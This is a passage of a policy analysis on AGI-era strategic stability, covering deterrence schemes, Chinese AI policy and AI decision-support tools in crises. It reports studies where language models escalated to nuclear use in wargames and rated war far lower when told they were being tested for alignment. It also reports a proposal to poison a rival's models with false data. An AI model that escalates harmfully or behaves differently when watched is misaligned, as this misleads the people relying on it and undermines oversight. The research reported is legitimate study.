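Two other contributors to the same collection disagree about what makes the approach to AGI dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames ambiguity. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. They tend to assume the worst, and each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles were, so she would rather get through the ambiguous period quickly, provided each side can roughly judge the other's progress from published tests and the size of its computing clusters.

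Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. The leading AI companies' policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do so first, and governments in a race will feel the same pressure. Making the nuclear rivalry tolerably stable took decades of diplomacy and strategic thinking, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. If leaders think a rival is about to neutralize their nuclear weapons, they may feel they have to strike first on incomplete information. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can step in.

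Kreps is right that ambiguity is dangerous, because it lets *q* drift away from the facts. Her remedy is less convincing, because it needs AI progress to be both fast and visible, and competition gives companies and governments reasons to hide what they have. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could test the model that produced its mathematics manuscripts of October 2026. Brundage's worry also looks more pressing than it did in 2025, because progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast than to Kreps's. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. When progress is both fast and hidden, leaders are more likely to form a mistaken belief and have less time to correct it.

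### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists hope the threat of preventive attack can make AI competition more stable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect a threatened state to sabotage the project first, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run, and to attack the data center if that failed. If every state knew this, none would dare make an all-out bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

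The scheme depends on each side reading the other correctly several times. The trailing state has to notice when a project is nearing superintelligence and distinguish it from a data center that runs chatbots for the public. If it sabotages the project, the leading state has to see a limited act, not the start of a war. The leading state also has to expect all this beforehand, or the threat won't restrain it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that this is difficult, and propose better communication, ways to verify what a data center is doing, and building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

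Critics doubt that the first step is possible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington then sabotages a harmless project, and China retaliates. Or the spies might miss a new model design that needs few chips, and Washington would do nothing until it was too late. Each government would also know that the other was watching for signs of a breakthrough, and might attack first if it thought the other was about to attack because of them.

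The United States and China would not be equally able to monitor each other's AI progress. AI Frontiers points out that American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although many of their models are public. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to make its AI look worse than it was.

Some analysts also doubt the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He sees no obvious threshold for attacking, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity for signs that it had crossed one. He also thinks the scheme reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was fairly stable because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas this scheme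 depends on both sides being ready to strike first. MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, agrees in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so adding stabilizing measures is better than hoping the temptation goes away. A model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports their view. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. In the model, the Chinese and US economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both countries choose sabotage when they play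 the game only once. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate, and the paper's later models allow for this.

Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that the temptation exists with or without a doctrine. But that doesn't answer the more serious objection, that small secret projects and unreleased models are hard to observe. A government that had promised to act against them would therefore be under pressure to attack when it was unsure.

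### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing for a rival's success instead of threatening to prevent it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War, when both superpowers acquired nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

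In the calculation, resilience lowers the chance that a Chinese attack on American AI would succeed, and the countermeasures lower America's loss if China gets ahead. If they cut *L* from 100 to 20 in the example, the United States would gain nothing by attacking even if it were certain that China was about to take the lead. This is the main advantage of Rideout over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Washington would not need an accurate estimate of how close China was to AGI, because most of the preparations would be useful anyway.

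Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programs. He admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

Neither plan does much about China's fear of the United States unless China prepares as well. Some American countermeasures might increase that fear, since a system that can defeat AI-enabled forces could also help in an attack. American companies own most of the data centers that would have to become more resilient, and Mueller expects these companies to resist spending money on protection if they aren't convinced they need it.

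### What China's leaders appear to believe

The likelihood of a preventive attack depends a good deal on whether Beijing thinks there is a single race to AGI that somebody will win. American companies often talk as if there is, but assuming that Chinese leaders agree would be mirror-imaging. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries and services, and that they are running several races at once, to develop models that need less computing, spread AI more widely through the economy, and put it in physical products such as robots and cars. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, so Chinese companies and the Chinese state may have somewhat different goals.

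Other observers broadly agree. According to most reports Mazarr has seen, Chinese officials view the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. An expert panel convened in January by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating the rivalry as a simple or symmetric race. Most of this evidence is Americans' interpretation of what Chinese officials think, so it is less direct than the officials' own deliberations would be.

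China's public policy fits Chan's account fairly well. The 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and a focus on applications, and acknowledged that China had gaps to close. The official goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is less informative, because a government could want to lead in one race or in several.

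Spending is harder to interpret. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on data centers. The Chinese government has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, with robotics as a key target. A state that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate all the others would presumably try to spend more on large training clusters. But Chan notes that Chinese companies are short of chips and capital, so they may be concentrating on efficiency and applications out of necessity.

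China's chip program looks much more like an emergency effort. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese chipmakers held 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023. But Beijing would want its own chips whether it was seeking AGI or just trying to keep its factories and phones supplied.

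Better evidence may come as China's supply of chips grows. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. If Beijing directed most of the new chips to one enormous training project, that would suggest it had come to believe in a decisive race. If it spread them among companies running models for ordinary customers, Chan's account would look stronger.

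Mueller raises the possibility that China is content to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, learning or stealing what it can, and trying to put the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. An increase in Chinese espionage would be more consistent with this strategy than with preparation for an attack. But a fast follower has to believe that it can still catch up. If Chinese leaders stopped believing that, perhaps after an abrupt American breakthrough, they could become much more dangerous without any change in their own AI.

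### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still send requests to such models in China through an application programming interface. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that China would ban exports of the most sensitive items outright, including the core technologies of models trained on key national data and of agents that serve national defense.

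Most of the draft is weak evidence that Beijing now regards AI as a decisive weapon, because almost any government would keep its defense systems and sensitive data from foreigners, whatever it thought about AGI. The exemptions are more informative, because Chinese leaders would probably not let companies give away models close to the frontier if they expected the best model to decide the balance of power. The draft therefore fits a belief in several races better than a belief in one. The text could still change, however, and a final version that restricted new open-weight releases would be evidence for a belief in one race.

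### Conviction and posturing

Leaders often have reasons to say things about AI that they don't believe. They may exaggerate its importance to attract investment, or play down their own progress to avoid alarming a rival. Chinese accounts of the country's draft export controls, for example, differ. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any specific country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called it a clear signal of China's resolve to protect its security and core technologies. Both descriptions were meant partly for foreigners, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

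An action is stronger evidence of what a leader believes about AI if it would be wasteful without that belief. A speech about leading the world in AI is weak evidence because a leader can easily give one without believing it. Giving away open-weight models has made Chinese AI popular with developers around the world, and ending the practice would put that popularity at risk. A government that ended it anyway would probably believe that secrecy had become more important. Taking scarce chips away from profitable companies for a single state project would be similarly convincing evidence.

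A statement's intended audience also affects how reliable it is. A government that misleads its own officials about its aims risks having them build the wrong things, so budgets and internal instructions are usually more reliable than interviews with foreign journalists. Statements that embarrass the speaker also deserve somewhat more weight. Xi had little to gain from exaggerating how far behind China was, although the admission may have helped him press officials to work harder.

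The timing of China's draft export controls on AI technology suggests that Beijing may have wanted something to bargain with. The draft came soon after Xi visited the United States, when the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Bargaining would seem the more likely motive if Beijing later gave up the controls in return for lower tariffs. Keeping them at some cost to its own exporters would be a sign of conviction.

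A rival that really feared a preventive attack might also disperse its data centers or move them underground. These moves would be worth noticing, but they would not show whether the rival planned to attack anyone, since a government with purely defensive aims would do the same.

### How American statements look from abroad

Chinese analysts have the same difficulty with American statements. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The congressional hearing at which Chan testified was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *The Free World Must Prevail*, an influential 2024 American essay from Situational Awareness, says that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must win. A Chinese official who took this literally would have reason to raise both *q* and *L*.

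A foreign reader might not be sure how far Washington agrees with the essay, which isn't government policy. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits if its rival is already nervous. He concedes that the US government has fairly little say in this, because AI companies and their backers exaggerate to attract investors. Chinese analysts therefore have to work out whether an American executive's prediction is a warning, a sales pitch or a sincere mistake.

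American actions probably influence rivals' beliefs more than American statements do. Mueller expects foreign audiences to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and to believe actions over words when the two conflict. The clearest example is the American export controls on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. In Chan's account, these and earlier restrictions on Huawei shocked the Chinese party-state and persuaded it to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. The controls slowed China's AI for a time, as Washington intended, but they also gave Beijing a strong reason to build an industry that American controls can't reach. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar reaction if the United States began a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Beijing would probably see it as a bid for dominance, even if Washington described it as defensive.

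These works give much better evidence of what Americans have said and done than of how Chinese leaders understood it. Analysts could learn more about that from Chinese military journals, internal speeches and the questions Chinese officials ask in the new talks on AI. If those officials kept returning to the most extreme American predictions, it would be a sign that Beijing was taking them seriously, and Washington could try to correct the impression before anyone acted on it.

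## How AI tools change what rival leaders see

Leaders see very little of a rival directly, so they rely on briefings, forecasts, exercises and pictures, all of which AI tools are starting to produce. A flaw in one of these tools can change what a government believes about a rival even when the rival has done nothing new.

Most of the public evidence concerns China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also have AI decision-support systems, but the PLA's requests describe what it wants in unusual detail.

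### Summaries of intelligence

A summarizing tool turns news, intercepted messages, satellite images and agents' reports into a brief. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application that a Chinese state-owned weapons institute filed in late 2024. The institute proposed further training an open-source Chinese language model on five kinds of intelligence, from public material to intercepted signals. Users would choose a template suited to their job. The template for policymakers and commanders includes action plans and policy recommendations, so the tool would recommend actions as well as summarize intelligence.

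Such a tool can invent facts or omit real ones. In 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities wrote that language models hallucinate (make up plausible falsehoods) too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. Omissions are harder to catch because someone who reads only the brief can't tell what is missing.

Politics can make both problems worse. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* argues that subordinates already filter what reaches Xi Jinping, and that models trained on their sanitized reports would give him false confidence. Haver sees a similar risk in models built to conform to Communist Party ideology. Some Chinese police academics worry instead that ChatGPT will bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

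The argument about filtering is plausible, but the institute offers no direct evidence that censored reports have gone into a military model. An AI tool could even bypass timid subordinates if it worked from foreign news and raw intercepts instead of officers' assessments. The danger is greatest if the tool relies on reports from officers who are afraid to deliver bad news. A leader might then believe an overly favorable assessment that they would have doubted if it had come from a general.

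### Predicting an opponent's moves

Forecasting tools use records of past events and current news to estimate what will happen next. In one request, the PLA sought software that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict "the future direction of such events". In others, it sought warnings of social unrest and political tension. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute cites a 2023 Chinese paper in which part of the PLA experimented with two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, as a way to outwit opposing militaries. North Korea has used machine learning to simulate artillery battles, and the researcher Hyuk Kim infers that it will apply the technology to strategic planning next.

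These tools are likely to be weakest on the questions leaders care about most. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) had language models assess the 2026 Middle East conflict using only what was known at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones involving many actors. Whether Washington would fight for Taiwan is a political question of that kind, with few precedents to learn from.

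Cronin worries most about leaders trusting such forecasts too much. Deterrence requires an adversary to believe a threat. If planners in Beijing or Pyongyang think they can already predict by computer what the United States will do, they may discount American statements and even military moves.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would fight for Taiwan, and an AI tool then forecasts that it would not. If the leader believes the tool is right with probability *r*, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of 0.6(1 − *r*) / [0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r*]. Washington then sends warships. The leader thinks this is twice as likely if the United States intends to fight as it is if the United States is bluffing.

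| Leader's estimate that the United States will fight | If the leader thinks the tool is right 70% of the time | If the leader thinks it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 60% | 60% |
| After the forecast | 39% | 7% |
| After the warships arrive | 56% | 14% |

The forecast and the warships are the same in both columns. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the leader in the last column has badly underestimated the risk of war by trusting the tool too much.

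Cronin accepts that AI might instead strengthen deterrence by giving leaders an accurate picture of the danger. If the United States did mean to fight, a good tool would forecast that, and the attack might never happen. But accurate information steadies a crisis only when it gives a potential attacker reason to hold back. Pruet and colleagues note that poor awareness can make states strike first out of fear, which was one reason for the transparency measures in arms control. Better awareness, they add, can encourage adventurism by showing a state that it would win or by exposing a gap in its enemy's defenses.

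Leaders may not trust AI advice so readily. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took a group of experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant. The experts wanted to know how the assistant worked before they relied on its advice, and they weighed that advice against the views of the people in the room, so it could have slowed their decisions. But one expert compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, which suggests that a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict it.

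Training probably affects how much people defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were more likely to use AI appropriately, apparently because of their training, although the study could not prove that training was the cause. This is worrying for China, because the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and weaker officers may be less able to tell when the systems are wrong.

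### Simulated crises

In a computer wargame, planners enter a scenario and a description of each side, and the software plays the opponent. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that its military uses such simulations as a substitute for combat experience. These wargames could mislead planners if the simulated enemy behaves differently from the real one.

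Language models can play an opponent in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Gemini used tactical nuclear weapons in 79% of its games, Claude in 86% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

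The models' forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, but could be badly wrong when time was running out. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four, yet it won six of its eight games with deadlines. On the last turn of one of these, Gemini forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had a record of not following through on threats. Instead, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini's forecast would have falsely reassured a leader who relied on it. Real crises also have deadlines, though Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario.

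Models look much less warlike in a different kind of test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The format may explain much of the difference, since Payne's models had to win a long contest, while these only had to answer single questions.

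Nuclear threats were more common. The share of crisis answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. The share also varied with the country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and asked everything in English, so they could not tell whether any model was too aggressive.

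The most useful result for judging wargames is how much the models' answers varied between runs. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. A planner who ran such a simulation only once could form a firm view of the enemy that a second run would contradict.

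The country where an AI model was developed is a poor guide to its behavior. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that Chinese models escalated differently from Western ones, and that all eight models escalated more when the instructions primed them to think about coercion. But in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, the two models that chose nuclear options most often were Chinese, and so was the one that chose them least often. Analysts have to test the specific model in a rival's simulator to know how the simulator behaves.

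Even tests of an AI tool can mislead leaders. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating across 32 scenarios was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The sentence was unusually blunt, and subtler hints might matter less. Still, a government could find a tool cautious in testing and then get much more aggressive advice from it in a real crisis. A foreign intelligence service testing the same model could also underestimate how aggressive its advice would be.

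### Fabricated images and messages

A fake video can influence leaders even if they know it is fake. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise, a false video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials might soon prove such a video false, but by then the public and Congress could be demanding a tougher response. Checking it would also take time. Once leaders expect fakes, they may dismiss a genuine message from the other side.

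The PLA is interested in both making fakes and detecting them. One request described an "intelligent deepfake system" that could swap people's faces and generate scenes with video and voice, and that had a searchable library of material in at least ten languages. Another was for four detection models and three sets of test data. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*, experts at the Academy of Military Science think generative AI can help undermine an adversary's morale. But their colleagues have warned that competitors could use fake technical documents to mislead Chinese intelligence.

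The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly recommends that the United States and its allies plant false indicators in open sources so that the PLA's models make bad predictions. This is risky because Washington could not control which bad predictions the models made. False data might make an invasion of Taiwan look too hard, but it might also make one look easy, or make an American attack look imminent.

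Leaders may also misread a real event because AI was involved. Once Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts heard that China had taken people out of its decision-making, they could not tell whether a person had ordered a Chinese move or a program had malfunctioned. In an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved.

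### Operation RYaN

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer to help judge whether the United States was about to attack it. Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 and began a collection program called RYaN, or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, sent its officers in the United States extensive instructions to look for signs of an imminent attack. Some Western observers dismissed the alert as propaganda, but a study by the CIA (1997) concluded that the Soviet fear of an attack was probably genuine.

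*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, reports that the KGB put the computer model into service in 1979, before the alert. The model contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

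| Soviet power (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

The KGB reportedly sent the results monthly to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. A heavily redacted passage also mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. However, the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently had no link to military operational plans.

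The design could produce alarming results without any change in American intentions. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by a third, the rating would have fallen from 60 to 45. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated the computer's measure of capability as a warning about intentions. The United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked, which should have made the analysts doubt their assumption.

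Better data would not have solved the problem. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. If the KGB's model showed Soviet leaders how vulnerable they were, it was probably right, and its accuracy would only have frightened them more.

The board suspected that a numerical model particularly appealed to the Kremlin because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers. The KGB had also told the Politburo that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model.

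In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. According to the National Security Archive, the wider maneuvers that autumn included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence, and participants repeatedly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes" by mistake. A Soviet officer watching for an attack could have taken these as signs of one. The Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge saw signs of unusual Soviet readiness and did nothing. The board thought they made the right decision, but made it on instinct.

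The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board said the Soviet leaders' reliance on the computer was probably a major factor in their perceptions, but admitted that its influence on the Politburo "is not clear". The leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe that, by Soviet calculations, cut their warning time to about eight minutes. RYaN is good evidence that a state can build an expensive system around its worst assumption, but weaker evidence that the system changed anyone's mind.

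### Inferring secrets from public data

AI may also let a state work out its rival's secrets. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets from technological ones. A social secret is a fact about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. It stays secret because of good security and because people are hard to predict. A technological secret is knowledge about the physical world or mathematics, which a clever enough person or AI can rediscover without stealing anything. For example, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years until others described it openly.

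A state can usually test what it infers about a rival's secret technology, for example by trying a code-breaking method to see if it works. It can therefore be more confident in such an inference than in a guess about a cabinet meeting, which is much harder to check. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 make it more plausible that AI could rediscover secret methods, though they don't show that AI has found any state's secrets. Leaders might also use an AI tool to combine a rival's supply orders, flight records and ministers' past decisions, none of them secret, and conclude that the rival's cabinet has decided not to fight. They might then trust this conclusion as much as a report from a spy who attended the meeting, even though it is only a forecast.

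The government on the other side may not know whether its secrets are safe, because its counterintelligence officers have nothing to find if nobody has stolen a document or bribed an official. It could reasonably assume the worst. AI could therefore make one side overconfident and the other nervous, even if the inference was wrong.

### What an outside service could observe

Foreign intelligence services can look for evidence on four questions about a rival's AI tools.

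| Question | Where evidence might appear | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools does the state buy? | Purchase requests, contracts, patents | Tools that forecast foreign leaders' decisions |
| Who receives the output? | Product specifications, intercepted messages, defectors | Forecasts that go straight to the top leaders |
| What data do developers train the tools on? | Patents, data purchases, contractors' claims | Heavy use of officers' own censored reports |
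| May officers contradict the tools? | Military journals, exercise reports, promotions | Superiors who punish officers for overruling a tool |

Purchases are the easiest to observe. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that several defense companies had won contracts to develop AI tools on a PLA procurement platform. A Chinese contractor says it has supplied the PLA with an intelligence tool based on DeepSeek, although Haver warns that sellers tend to exaggerate. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many were probably for experiments. The requests are no longer online, and the collection did not include classified ones.

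Patents can reveal an AI tool's intended users and training data. The weapons institute's application says military specialists would check and update some of the data, but it does not show whether they could include unwelcome facts. An outside intelligence service could download the same open-source model and question it, but the PLA's version might answer differently because of further training.

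Whether officers may contradict a tool is probably the most important question and the hardest to answer. Published Chinese writing is mildly reassuring. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, said that large models cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, finds that many PLA decision makers are starting to recognize the difficulties of using AI and the weaknesses it could create. But an officer who can criticize AI in a newspaper may still be afraid to tell a general that an AI forecast is wrong.

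Western governments learned a good deal about RYaN from a human source, the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, who later defected to Britain. The FBI also noticed that from 1982 Soviet spies were trying harder to obtain American military plans, but the intelligence community never included this in its analysis. In 1984, two American intelligence estimates still stated that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict with the United States.

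## Which military applications advanced AI might make possible

AI may change what a rival's armed forces can do as well as what its leaders see, but a better model is not enough by itself. Even if a model used ocean physics to suggest new ways to find submarines, people would still have to turn those methods into sensors, test them at sea, build them in quantity and give them to trained crews. For any feared weapon, analysts can ask which of these steps remain, how much AI could speed up each one, and what an outsider would see in the meantime.

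### From a model to a weapon

Discovery means finding an idea that works in principle. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) expect AI to change discovery most where answers are easy to check. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of over a million dollars. AI agents could invent and test a thousand methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At less than a dollar each, these attempts could be worth making even if each were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea. However, each attempt must have some chance of success, and the attempts must not all be variations on the same bad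 idea.

Engineering turns the idea into a design. AI helps a great deal here if engineers can simulate the device accurately. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, and Generous and colleagues calculate that faster chips alone would not have brought that gain until 2045. Weapons designers use similar physics simulations. But a simulation may leave out unknown effects, so designers also need full-scale tests. AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing more informative ones, but it can't shorten the time a test physically takes, such as the time a submarine needs to cross an ocean.

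| Step | How far AI could speed it | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Enormously, if answers are cheap to check | Heavy use of computers, but little else |
| Engineering | A great deal, if simulations are accurate | Orders for unusual parts, prototypes |
| Full-scale testing | Slightly, by reducing the number of tests | Closed sea or air space, signals from test vehicles |
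| Production | Somewhat, through automated factories | New plants, purchases of materials |
| Fielding | Somewhat, through simulated training | New units, manuals, exercises |

The later steps are easier to observe, so a weapon that needs all five steps should give some warning. Software may need only the first two steps and a little testing on the developer's own machines.

### What AI has discovered so far

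In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues called it an open question whether AI could make discoveries as novel as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or the quantum algorithms for breaking encryption. Three months earlier, Generous and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that many results in computer science had relied on. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets *n* true-or-false switches so that every condition on a list holds, with each condition involving at most three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis held that the time needed by any method must grow exponentially with *n*. The AI found a method whose time grows more slowly.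 According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof came in a form that a computer could check, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. AI has also found new results in cryptography.

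These results show that AI can find ideas that experts have missed for decades. They are much weaker evidence about weapons, because a computer can check every step of a proof without any physical testing. The OpenAI model behind the mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried. That is a very good result in mathematics, where researchers can discard failed attempts at little expense. A navy that had to build each proposed sensor and test it at sea could hardly afford ten failures for every success.

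A mathematical problem also comes with all its rules, while an engineer may not know how salt water, noise and tired crews will affect a device. Pruet and colleagues quote a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could even slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories that researchers then keep using.

From 1994 to 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. Generous and colleagues estimate that at this rate it would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, an AI system that came close to laboratory accuracy within a few years. AlphaFold could be trained and checked on the many structures biologists had already measured. AI is therefore more likely to produce a military surprise in fields with large stores of good measurements, such as sonar recordings, than in fields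 where every new measurement requires an explosive test.

### Codebreaking

Codebreaking is the military application closest to pure mathematics. A codebreaker knows at once whether a method works, because the message becomes readable, and can use the method without a factory.

Past codebreaking breakthroughs could not always be used right away. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking common codes with a quantum computer, and engineers were still working toward a suitable machine twenty years later. In the meantime, the US standards agency announced a competition to find codes that would resist the method. Defenders would have no such notice if the method ran on ordinary computers, and Pruet and colleagues point out that organizations would need years to replace their codes even if mathematicians already had better ones.

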